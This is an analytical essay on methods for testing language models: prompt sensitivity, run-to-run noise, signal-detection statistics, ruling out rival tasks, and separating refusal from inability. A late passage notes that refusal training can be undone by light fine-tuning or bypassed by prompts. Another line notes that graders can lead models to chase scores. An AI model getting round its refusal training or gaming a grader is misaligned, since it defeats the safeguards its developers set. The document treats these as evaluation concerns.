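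The dispute over prompt sensitivity is still open. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) describes the problem as well documented, though one of its striking examples, a 45-point gap, comes from Llama-2-70B-chat, another 2023 model. The largest early figures are a poor guide to current models, but a tester can't assume that irrelevant changes to a prompt will have no effect. The test has to include such changes and use a scoring rule that accepts equivalent answers.

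Changing one thing at a time also helps. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires different versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format and scoring. If one version asks for a letter and another for a sentence, a difference in the results may come from how the answers are read.

### How often answers change by themselves

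A model's answers can also change when the tester has changed nothing. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of the same task on GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the 43 requirements.

Repeated runs of the original inputs give a baseline for how often the answer changes without rewording. Suppose the answer changes in 8% of 200 rewordings and in 6% of 200 plain repetitions. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, so the rewording may have had no effect.

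If each prompt is run only once, random differences between runs are counted as effects of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in a model's scores into item difficulty, the effect of changing the prompt, and differences between runs. The last two can't be separated when each prompt has only one run, so the paper treats its estimate of the prompt effect as an upper bound.

Noise between runs can be larger than the effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between runs of the same model with the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variation in how much the models produced, while the choice of prompt accounted for only 4%. A tester who ran each prompt once could easily mistake noise for an effect of the prompt.

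Giving consistent answers to a repeated prompt is not enough to pass a test of invariance, because a model's answers may still change when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails*, some models gave very stable lists of genes when they received the same prompt again, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning could produce lists with hardly any overlap. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been legitimate.

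Whether to add more runs or more queries depends on where the variation comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates *data variance* (D), which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction variance* (P), which comes from sampling the answers. For N questions with K runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √((D + P/K) / N)

More runs reduce only the part due to sampling. For example, if D is 0.03 and P is 0.06, 200 questions with one run each give a 95% margin of about 4.2 percentage points. Five runs each reduce it to 2.8, but no number of runs can bring it below 2.4 without more questions. Likewise, ten rewordings of each of 20 sums give a less precise estimate than one rewording of each of 200 sums, because results for the same sum tend to be correlated.

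### Measuring how well the responses separate

The tester can combine the two rates using signal detection theory. Its standard example is a listener who says whether a faint tone was present. Someone who says "yes" on every trial catches every tone, but also raises a false alarm on every trial without one. The tester can then measure how well the listener distinguishes the two kinds of trial separately from how readily they say "yes".

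In a test of a language model, a changed output counts as a "yes". Let H be the rate of changed outputs after relevant changes to the input, and F the rate after irrelevant ones. H is the model's sensitivity, and 1 − F is its invariance. As in the repaired test, H should include only changes for which the task calls for a different answer. A change from 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 should be scored under F, because both sums are 57.

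The two statistics are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, positive for higher rates and negative for lower ones. The *discriminability*, d′, is 0 if the output changes equally often in both groups, and grows as the rates move apart. The *criterion*, c, is negative for a model that changes its output readily and positive for one that tends to keep it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two statistics to study when models decide to act.

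Consider an invented example with 200 pairs of each kind. The model changes its answer after 188 of the relevant changes and 16 of the irrelevant ones, so H = 0.94 and F = 0.08. Then z(H) is about 1.555 and z(F) about −1.405, which gives

d′ = 1.555 + 1.405 = 2.96

c = −½ (1.555 − 1.405) ≈ −0.07

The model separates the two kinds of change well and has almost no overall bias towards changing or keeping its answers. The 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 3 percentage points for H and 4 for F. The resulting margin for d′ is about ±0.4.

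The same calculation gives a d′ of 0 for the two models that could each pass half of the original test, because each model's two rates are equal. A model that always outputs 57 never changes its answer, so both its rates are 0. The bell curve has no position for a rate of exactly 0, so the usual correction adds half a change to the count and one pair to the total, which makes each rate 0.5/201, or about 0.0025. A model that picks a random number from 50 to 60 changes its answer 10 times out of 11 on average, whatever the tester does.

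| Invented model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.94 | 0.08 | 2.96 | −0.07 |
| Changes its answer readily | 0.99 | 0.265 | 2.95 | −0.85 |
| Tends to keep its answer | 0.735 | 0.01 | 2.95 | 0.85 |
| Always outputs 57 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Picks at random from 50 to 60 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | −1.34 |

The first three models have nearly the same d′, so on the signal-detection account they separate the changes about equally well. They still behave quite differently, because one of the other two leans towards changing its answers and the other towards keeping them. Subtracting F from H would give 0.86 for the first model and 0.725 for the other two, which would make the first look better at separating the changes.

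The formulas assume that the evidence for a change follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of change. This may not be true of language models, and a tester cannot check it from a single pair of rates. The tester should therefore publish H and F along with d′, so that readers who doubt the assumption still have the rates.

H counts any change in the answer, so the tester can add a stricter count of how often the answer changed in the way the task requires. A high d′ doesn't identify the task, since a model that multiplied the numbers could produce much the same rates.

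### Robot instructions that differ by a word

A benchmark from September 2026 measures both halves of the test on the same material. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) recorded 85 situations with a real robot, each with a fixed list of objects the robot could inspect or actions it could take. A language model receives the situation as text, along with an instruction, and must output the robot's choice in a machine-readable format.

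The instructions contain four types of constraint: not acting on an object, leaving objects out, choosing a set number of them, and doing things in a certain order. Liu and colleagues wrote 988 families of instructions with one constraint and 102 with two or three, such as "Inspect exactly the following 2 objects: object_3 and object_4, excluding object_2." A family includes rewordings that preserve the task and edits that change it. The researchers defined the constraints in symbols before writing the sentences, so a program could check that each instruction had exactly one right answer.

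They tested four models at temperature 0, and counted a choice as correct only if it matched the right one exactly, including the order where that mattered. Outputs that the program couldn't read counted as wrong. The results, as proportions, were:

| Model | Accuracy, one constraint | Accuracy, combined constraints | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.843 |
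| OLMo-2 7B | 0.878 | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.667 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.755 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.844 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.471 |

All four models did better at keeping the right choice after a rewording than at updating it after a real change. The scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 102, which suggests they come from the 102 families with combined constraints. If so, Mistral's two scores differ by only six families, which could be chance, while Qwen's differ by 19.

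Liu and colleagues also looked at combined instructions whose constraints the model had each handled correctly on their own. Mistral got only 61% of these right and GLM-5 got 82%. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest accuracy on combined instructions overall but got all of these right, because the measure leaves out every case in which the model had failed on one of the parts.

A pair counts towards the invariance or sensitivity score only if both of the model's choices are correct, so these scores differ from 1 − F and H. A model that chose the same wrong object before and after a rewording would fail on invariance, although its output never changed. Like contrast consistency, both scores would be zero for a model that makes the same mistake every time.

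The scores therefore don't separate what a model tried to do from whether it succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B got about a third of the combined instructions wrong, and those errors alone could explain much of its low invariance. The gap between the two scores is also hard to interpret, because an edited instruction may be harder than a reworded one. Finding H and F would require going back to the models' choices and comparing them with each other instead of with the answer key.

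Kim and colleagues, whose prompts emphasised one possible answer over the others, used a measure that leaves out correctness. Their *frame sensitivity* is the share of items that receive different labels under at least two of four prompts. This is closer to a rate of change, but it has the same drawback as counting agreement across 12 prompts, because more items will change at least once as more prompts are added. Counting changed pairs avoids this problem.

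### Setting thresholds before the test

No value of d′ marks when a model begins to pursue a task. What rates are good enough depends on how the tester will use the result. A firm whose customers phrase the same question in many ways may care most about F, whereas someone who suspects that a model is recalling old answers will look first at H.

The whole margin around each rate has to meet the threshold, not just the rate itself. Suppose a tester requires H to be above 0.90 and F below 0.10. In the worked example, H is 0.94 and the lower end of its margin is just under 0.91, so it meets the requirement. F is 0.08, but the upper end of its margin is about 0.12, so the 200 irrelevant changes tested are too few to show that F is below 0.10. At a rate of 0.08, the tester would need about 700.

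The tester therefore has many choices to make, and can easily make them in a way that favours the expected result. Su and colleagues found that they could make any of the models they compared rank first by picking the right separator. The tester must also decide how to count outputs that the program can't read. Suppose that ten of the 16 changed answers in the worked example were unreadable. Counting them as changes gives an F of 0.08 and a d′ of 2.96, while discarding them gives an F of 6/190, or about 0.03, and a d′ of 3.41.

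Harding and Sharadin's protocol calls for pre-registration, meaning that the tester writes down the plan for the test before collecting results. The plan should contain the list of changes, the rule for comparing outputs, the treatment of refusals and unreadable text, the number of runs and the thresholds. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* also plans controls in which the researchers break the connection they are testing. If the score stays high in such a control, it was measuring something other than that connection.

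Testers can rarely foresee every form an answer will take, so they may need to look at some outputs before choosing a comparison rule. They can run a small set of queries, settle on the rule, and then apply it unchanged to new queries.

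## Ruling out rival tasks

Suppose a model multiplies numbers when asked to add them, so it answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 782. It outputs 816 when the tester changes 23 to 24, and 782 again when the tester rewords the original question. The model therefore meets both conditions in Harding and Sharadin's Definition 11 for being directed at addition.

The paper's wider requirement that the task be the *best* explanation of the output closes this gap. The paper presents Definition 11 as only one way to check that requirement. Here, the model produced 782 and 816, as "it is multiplying" predicts, whereas "it is adding" predicts 57 and 58.

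A tester can check the two conditions for one task alone, but has to compare that task with others to call it the best explanation.

### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

After listing the rival tasks, the tester picks inputs on which they call for different outputs. Multiplication is an easy rival to rule out because it gives a different answer to almost every sum, though a tester who asked only for 2 + 2 would miss it. Other rivals agree with addition on the original question:

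| Query | Add | Add each column without carrying | Add 34 to the first number | Always output 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 34 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 24 + 34 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| 27 + 35 | 62 | 52 | 61 | 57 |

Harding and Sharadin change 23 to 24, which rules out only the last of these rivals. The sum 27 + 35 would give a different answer under each of the four tasks. A single answer could still be a slip, so the tester needs to try several inputs of this kind and count how many of the model's outputs match each task.

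### Word overlap mistaken for logic

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used this method on models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right by understanding both sentences, or by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. These two approaches give different answers on whether "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". It does not follow, even though all its words appear in the other sentence.

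They suspected this shortcut because, in the training portion of MNLI, a standard benchmark for the task, the overlap rule gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for only 261. They also considered two narrower rules, one that applies when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, and another that applies when it is a complete grammatical unit of the first.

Their test set, HANS, has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. In half of the templates the second sentence follows, so the rules are right, and in the other half they are wrong. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, it got these percentages right:

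| Rule that applies | Pairs on which the rule is right | Pairs on which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | 95 | 16 |
| They form an unbroken run | 99 | 4 |
| They form a grammatical unit | 98 | 16 |

A model that was merely confused by the sentences would do no better or worse than guessing, which gives about 50% in every cell. The scores in the last column are far below that, as expected if a model uses the overlap rule, which would get nearly all of those sentences wrong.

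Some of the sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy. They did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not using the rules. Three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97%.

Harding and Sharadin describe this work as showing that such rules largely explain BERT's high benchmark scores, but the counts support a narrower claim. The overlap rule applied to only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, less than 1%. If the test questions were similar, a rule that applies so rarely cannot explain a score of 84%, although a looser one, such as "the more shared words, the more likely it follows", might explain more of it. HANS is therefore strong evidence of what BERT did when all the words overlapped, but weak evidence of what it did otherwise.

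Even on HANS, the rule did not predict all of BERT's answers. BERT got no pairs right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, but it got 39% right when the first sentence joined two people with "and", as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor".

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100%. BERT might have learned only the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. In one run, they left out the pairs in which a passive first sentence implied the second, but kept those in which it did not. BERT then got all the omitted pairs wrong. They suggest that it had learned another shortcut, which was to treat any passive first sentence as a sign that the second did not follow.

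### Memorised causes and effects

Recall is another rival to reasoning. According to Harding and Sharadin, a 2023 evaluation of causal reasoning by Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, an existing dataset for telling causes from effects. GPT-4 could therefore have answered correctly about these pairs without causal reasoning.

Tests for memorisation typically give a model part of an item and check whether it can supply the rest. This works because the rival tasks require different outputs. Someone who understands how altitude affects temperature can say which is the cause, but this would not help them complete an entry in a dataset they had never seen.

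Such a test shows that the model could have recalled the answers, but not that it did. A meteorologist who knew the dataset by heart could still work out the answer about altitude. Harding and Sharadin write that a model that succeeds because of contaminated data will fail on an unseen case, but this holds only if the model has no other way of reaching the answer. To find out whether it does, the tester needs new pairs, just as the tests with altered puzzles and competition problems needed new versions.

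New pairs would not rule out every shortcut. Kıcıman and colleagues warned that a model might succeed by "exploiting some structure in the questions". For example, if the cause always came first, a model could get full marks by choosing whatever came first. Reversing the order would expose this shortcut, because the model would then choose the effect.

### Examples with reversed labels

Many prompts include worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", before the new review the model has to classify. A model that labels the new review correctly could be following the pattern in the examples, or it could be ignoring them and using what it learned in training about the words "positive" and "negative".

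Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, separated these tasks by swapping the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They used 16 examples of each class and still scored the answers by the ordinary labels. With two classes, a model that used its prior knowledge should therefore score above 50%, and one that followed the examples should score below 50%.

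The average score of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with ordinary examples to 22.5% with reversed ones. Small models' scores changed little and often stayed above 50%. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%, but versions trained on instructions never fell clearly below chance.

Text-davinci-002 still did not follow the examples every time. If it had, and had read the reviews as accurately as before, it would have scored 9.7%. We would expect its score of 22.5% if it followed the examples on about 84% of the items and used its prior knowledge on the rest.

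Another of their experiments removed the conflict by replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar". Prior knowledge does not link either word to "positive", so a model has to learn what the labels mean from the examples. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the label reversal on eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with up to eight in-context examples. It concludes, mainly from a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, that such models cannot learn reversed labels. But this rate counts outputs that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

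The paper's other figures are more useful. On one set of film reviews, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the ordinary label 47.4% of the time and the reversed label 52.6%. It may have followed the examples about half the time, or the conflicting labels may have reduced it to guessing.

Tasks with three labels can help distinguish these possibilities. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Krishna Kumar replaced each label in the examples with the next in a cycle. On MNLI, the model gave the true label 58.9% of the time, the label the examples called for 27.0%, and the remaining label 14.1%. It chose the examples' label almost twice as often as the other wrong one, which is some evidence that it was following the examples. On SNLI, a similar benchmark, it chose these two wrong labels 23.8% and 22.3% of the time, which is hardly any evidence of following. A tester would also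 need to know which mistakes the model makes with ordinary examples.

Whether a model follows reversed labels depends on its training as well as its size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, could learn reversed labels from examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that instruction training weakened this ability and that training models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored it. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models handled a reversed yes-or-no task much better than a model given only the examples.

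Examples can also lead a model to do something other than classify or use prior knowledge. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, eight examples of naming an animal from a short description. When every example had the label "cat", the models were right about descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. This result is ambiguous, because "always output cat" is a reasonable reading of eight examples that all say "cat".

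Liu ruled out that reading by labelling the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "vex" and "orb", so that there was no single label to repeat. The models still gave these five words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. This result fits the task "choose one of the labels shown" better than "name the animal" or "repeat the label".

Written definitions can conflict with prior knowledge too. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had models sort political texts using a codebook, a list of labels with a definition for each. They then moved every definition to a different label, so that "rally", for example, might have the definition of another kind of protest. These are the results for Mistral-7B, as percentages of its outputs:

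| Texts | Fits the new definition | Fits the label's original definition | Another label | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (8 labels) | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Political violence (12 labels) | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Party platforms (49 labels) | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Choosing among the eight protest labels at random would fit the new definition 12.5% of the time, so there is no sign that the model followed the new definitions for the protest texts. For all three sets of texts, the better explanation is that the model keeps to the original definitions. But for political violence, that explanation predicts only about a fifth of the outputs, and nearly two thirds fit neither task.

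These are mostly small or old models. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on problems that redefine a familiar term, and the models got between 71% and 86% right. Those percentages correspond to five or six right out of seven, and the whole benchmark has only 30 problems, so the results are weak evidence that newer models follow definitions more reliably.

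### A mixture of two tasks

Comparing two rivals can give a misleadingly clear result. Imagine 20 inputs on which tasks A and B call for different answers. The model gives A's answer 14 times and B's answer 6 times. Suppose that a model doing either task gives that task's answer with probability 0.90, the other task's answer with probability 0.05, and some other answer with probability 0.05. The probability of the 20 results, known as the *likelihood*, is

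for A: 0.90¹⁴ × 0.05⁶

for B: 0.05¹⁴ × 0.90⁶

Dividing the first by the second gives (0.90/0.05)⁸ = 18⁸, so the results favour A over B by about 11 billion to one.

A is a far better explanation than B, but still a poor one. A model doing A should give B's answer only about once in 20 inputs, and would do so six or more times in only about three tests out of 10,000.

Suppose instead that the model does A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It then gives A's answer with probability 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645, and B's with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305. Compared with A alone, the likelihood is higher by a factor of

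(0.645/0.90)¹⁴ × (0.305/0.05)⁶ ≈ 490

Choosing 70% after seeing 14 out of 20 favours the mixture. If we instead average the likelihood over every proportion from 0% to 100%, weighted equally, the mixture still beats pure A by about 140 to one.

So a model may pursue different tasks on different inputs, and it can be a mistake to ask which single task it was doing. It may also switch at random between tasks on the same input. The tester can tell these cases apart by running each of the 20 inputs many times. A model that does A on some inputs and B on others will mostly repeat its answer to each input, while a model that switches at random will give both answers to most inputs.

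The conclusion also depends on the figure of 0.05. A model that always did A, but gave B's answer by mistake 30% of the time, would fit the results just as well as the mixture. The tester therefore has to estimate how often such mistakes occur, preferably from inputs that give the model no reason to do B.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, describe models that process images in this way. Such a model can say how many legs a peacock has by counting the legs in the picture or by recalling that peacocks have two. These methods agree on an ordinary photograph but not on one edited to show three legs. The probability of an answer is then

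P(answer) = Σ_s P(answer | s) × P(s)

where s is a way of getting the answer and P(s) is how likely the model is to use it.

One experiment tested whether worked examples would make models rely more on the picture. Across five tasks, including naming colours and counting legs, 16 examples raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on edited images but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both kinds of image. But accuracy on ordinary images was already high, leaving little room for improvement.

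The results for counting legs are harder to explain away. Accuracy rose by 29.4 points on edited images and fell by 6.3 points on ordinary ones. We would expect this if the model had switched from recalling the number of legs to counting them and sometimes miscounted, because recall would have given the right answer for an ordinary animal.

### Shortcuts that always work

To find out whether a number is divisible by three, you can add up its digits and check whether the total is divisible by three. This shortcut always works, and a person who uses it is still testing divisibility. A task normally leaves the method open, so the digit rule is a way of doing the task rather than a rival to it.

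The word-overlap rule is different because it sometimes gives the wrong answer. It was right for 89% of the MNLI training pairs it applied to, but it is easy to write pairs for which it is wrong. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, that makes it a rival to the task, like Kevin's sorting of vases by their condition.

Some philosophers would require more than reliable success. On one view that Harding and Sharadin mention, someone shows competence only if their accuracy comes from responding to the right considerations. A vase's condition seems to be the wrong consideration for identifying forgeries, even if every forgery happens to be shabby. This view often agrees with Harding and Sharadin's own, because an accidental connection could fail in some possible case, while no number could break the digit rule. The two views differ over a shortcut that works by accident but never fails in the setting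 where someone uses it. Harding and Sharadin would grant an ability limited to that setting.

Which rival tasks a tester must rule out depends on how the task is stated. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal in a photograph has. If it will only ever see ordinary animals, it can answer correctly by recalling the usual number, and a firm that needs only correct answers may be satisfied. If the task is to report what the picture shows, recall is a rival, and a tester can detect it with a photograph edited to change the number of legs. If the task requires a particular method and another method would always give the same outputs, no input can distinguish the two. The later discussion of internal evidence takes up that case.

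### Choosing among endless rivals

However many sums a tester tries, some rival task will fit all the results. One example is "add, unless one of the numbers is 7,413, in which case output 5". The tester can rule this out by trying a sum with 7,413, but a similar rival can be made with any number not yet tried. The tester therefore has to decide which rivals are worth testing.

A general preference for simpler tasks would not be enough to rule out rival tasks. It would exclude the rule about 7,413, but it would also favour word overlap over logic, since comparing words is simpler than working out what follows from a sentence.

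A more useful question is whether anything in the model's training or prompt would make the rival likely. McCoy and colleagues could point to thousands of training pairs that the overlap rule labels correctly. Worked examples in a prompt make a model more likely to copy their labels, and an automatic grader may make it more likely to pursue the score instead of the task. Nothing comparable supports an exception for 7,413. If the model did output 5 for a sum containing that number, the tester would have a reason to take the exception seriously and should check it on new sums containing 7,413. The original output cannot test the rule, because the tester made up the rule to fit it.

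If a firm cares only about the inputs its product will receive, it can also ignore rival tasks that differ from the task being tested only on other inputs.

To test a rival task, the tester can sometimes write a program that does only that task and see how much of the model's success it reproduces. Mishra and colleagues did this after improving their models' scores by adding the most similar labelled texts to the prompt. Their program ignored the codebook and output the most common label among those texts. On the two tasks with substantial gains, it recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. The models may therefore have gained mostly by using the neighbouring labels, although the higher scores could have been mistaken for better use of the codebook's definitions. When the researchers changed only the labels on the added texts, the models' outputs shifted towards the new labels.

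The tester should also count the outputs that no task on the list predicts. Mishra and colleagues found that most of Mistral's outputs for political violence fitted neither of the two sets of definitions. Readers would not have known this if the paper had reported only which set fitted more outputs.

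## Telling not trying from not being able

A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model was attempting the task. If a model is marked wrong on 600 of 1,000 sums because it refused to answer most of those 600, its score is little evidence of how well it can add.

According to Harding and Sharadin, people who build and test models mostly count a model as able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. By this standard, a model can fail because of a bad prompt and still have the ability, just as Kevin keeps his ability to spot forgeries when someone dims the lights. But a model that succeeds by recalling the answers also counts as able. Harding and Sharadin keep the standard and add a condition about trying.

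### Ability as success when trying

*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces this kind of account to the philosopher G. E. Moore. In 1912, Moore proposed that a person can do something, in the sense that matters to free will, if they would do it if they chose to. Later philosophers replaced choosing with trying, partly because people do some things without first choosing to.

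Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models in their Definition 10. A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across queries:

if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task.

Because the definition requires only *some* set of conditions, a model that fails with one prompt can still have the ability if it succeeds with another. The "if" excludes outputs that were not attempts, so a refusal doesn't count against the ability, nor does a memorised answer count in its favour. How reliably the model must succeed depends on the task. A single success at producing hate speech, for example, may be worrying enough.

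They turn the definition into a protocol with five steps:

1. Fix the task and its success condition, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Put every query to the model and record the output.
4. Apply a pre-registered test for trying to each output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Look for a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the queries it attempted. If there is one, the model can do the task. If there is none, it cannot.

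Step 4 can use either the two-part behavioural test or the repaired version that compares patterns of outputs. This step requires many outputs because the tester needs changed versions of every query. With 500 queries, four prompts and six changed versions of each query, the model has to produce 14,000 outputs, including those for the original queries.

A positive result in step 5 is easier to establish than a negative one, because a tester can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions under which it succeeds, but would have to rule out every possible set to show that it lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Mirchandani and colleagues, who significantly improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the tokenizer split the text. A tester who had varied only the wording of the prompt would have underestimated those models.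 "The model failed under every condition we tried" is therefore a safer conclusion than "the model cannot do it", and it is stronger when the conditions are more varied.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Kittle imagines Mary and Marty, who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but Mary only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only to classical music. Both would fail in silence, and only Mary would appear to have the ability at a heavy metal concert. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison should use the prompt that suits each model best, as long as the model is still attempting the task. A prompt containing the answer would not qualify, because the model could succeed by repeating it.

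### How the protocol can mislead

Definition 10 becomes trivial if the tester uses correct answers to detect trying. A model that picks a random number from 50 to 60 will sometimes be right by chance when tested on sums whose answers lie in that range. If the tester counts only the right answers as attempts, every attempt is a success and the model appears perfect at addition. By the same reasoning, any model would count as able to do any task that it ever gets right.

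Harding and Sharadin avoid this mistake because their test for trying does not require success. But a tester can still make it in a less obvious way, by counting an output as an attempt only if the model also answers several changed versions of the sum correctly. A model that always makes the tens digit one too high would then be credited with no attempts, and a model that makes occasional slips would be credited mainly with attempts at sums that are easy for it. The test for trying has to accept wrong answers that change in the right way when the sum changes. A tester can check this by writing a program that adds but makes frequent slips, and running the test on its outputs. If hardly any pass, the test is measuring skill rather than trying.

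Definition 10 also has a problem when the model rarely or never tries. A model that outputs "hello" in response to every sum never attempts addition. In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true when its first half is false. On that reading, the model would satisfy the definition, and we would have to say that it can add. Harding and Sharadin do not discuss this case, but they warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a very narrow range of queries.

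Suppose a model attempts 40 out of 1,000 sums and gets 38 right. Its success rate on those 40 is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 83% to 99%. But this interval applies to the other 960 sums only if they are like the 40, and the model may have attempted only the easiest. If it had attempted all 1,000, it could have got anywhere from 38 to 998 right.

Searching for favourable conditions makes this worse, because a tester who tries enough prompts may find one that leads the model to attempt only easy sums. The tester should therefore decide in advance on a minimum number of attempts at each level of difficulty, and publish the number of discarded outputs next to the success rate.

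### What a refusal shows

Suppose a tester asks a model for a phishing email aimed at a bank's customers, and it outputs "I can't help with that." The tester changes the bank to a parcel firm and gets the same reply. The model has not met the sensitivity condition for writing phishing emails, so the tester discards both replies under the protocol. They are not evidence that the model would write a bad phishing email, or that it is unable to write one, since training can produce the words "I can't" whatever the model is able to do.

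Harding and Sharadin suggest that their test could give a more principled, perhaps even automatic, way to recognise the "reasonable attempts" that Zou and colleagues counted. But refusals can also vary with the request. A model might answer one request with "I can't help you impersonate a bank" and another with "I can't help you impersonate a parcel firm", and neither reply contains an email. So the tester has to check for the changes that the task calls for, such as an email that names the right firm.

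Some replies that look like refusals are evidence of inability. A model may answer easy questions and reply "I don't know" to hard ones. If the tester discards those replies as non-attempts, the results leave out questions the model would have got wrong. The tester can ask those questions again and tell the model to guess. If the guesses are no better than chance, the model probably could not have answered the questions, at least with that prompt.

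Developers often train models to refuse through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they prefer, and its scores guide further training of the original model. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most tasks this changes how often a model tries, but not how well it does when it tries. They note that this training changes the weights far less than the earlier training did, and that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. A little further training can also undo its effect, and suitable prompts can bypass it. These last two observations are stronger evidence, because in both cases the model produced what it had previously refused to produce.

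A safety tester therefore needs to measure both how often the model attempts the harmful task and how well it does the task when it tries. The first measurement should cover ordinary use as well as cases where someone is trying to get around the model's training. A model that nearly always refuses but would do the task expertly poses a different risk from one that tries readily and does it badly.

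### Example prompts, written reasoning and fine-tuning

A prompt can raise a model's score by making it attempt more queries or by making its attempts more successful. If T stands for trying and S for success, the overall success rate is

P(S) = P(T) × P(S | T) + P(not T) × P(S | not T)

The last term covers right answers that the model reached while doing something else. These invented results for 1,000 sums leave it at zero:

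| Prompt | Attempts | Correct attempts | Score on all sums | Success rate on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 400 | 300 | 30% | 75% |
| Question with examples | 900 | 675 | 67.5% | 75% |
| Question with examples and written reasoning | 900 | 855 | 85.5% | 95% |

The examples more than doubled the number of attempts but did not change the share of attempts that succeeded. A tester who saw only the overall scores might wrongly think that the examples had made the model much better at adding.

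Harding and Sharadin expect roughly this pattern. They think worked examples help a model settle on the right task. They think *chain-of-thought* prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, makes each attempt more likely to succeed without changing the number of attempts.

This is a reasonable first guess, but it won't always be right. Examples may also show the model how to do the task or what form the answer should take. Written reasoning could change what the model attempts, for example by leading it to refuse or to read the question differently. The protocol doesn't depend on the guess, because the tester can count the attempts under each prompt.

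Under Definition 10, a model can add even if it adds well only when it writes out its working, because the instruction to do so is a background condition. A firm whose product allows only one-word replies needs a narrower claim about what the model can do under that limit. Harding and Sharadin allow for such claims by including abilities that are specific to a setting. To test for one, the tester holds fixed whatever the user cannot change.

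Fine-tuning is different because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success does not directly show that the original had the ability. They still treat that success as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They also suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

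Fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability as well as get it to use one it already had. GPT-4o mini, for example, solved almost no eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzles until researchers fine-tuned it on others, and it is hard to say how much of the ability it had before. A tester could instead fine-tune the model on only a few easy examples, which show what the task is but not how to solve the harder cases. If the model then solves hard cases it had failed before, the training is more likely to have changed what it was attempting.

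### A model that cannot try

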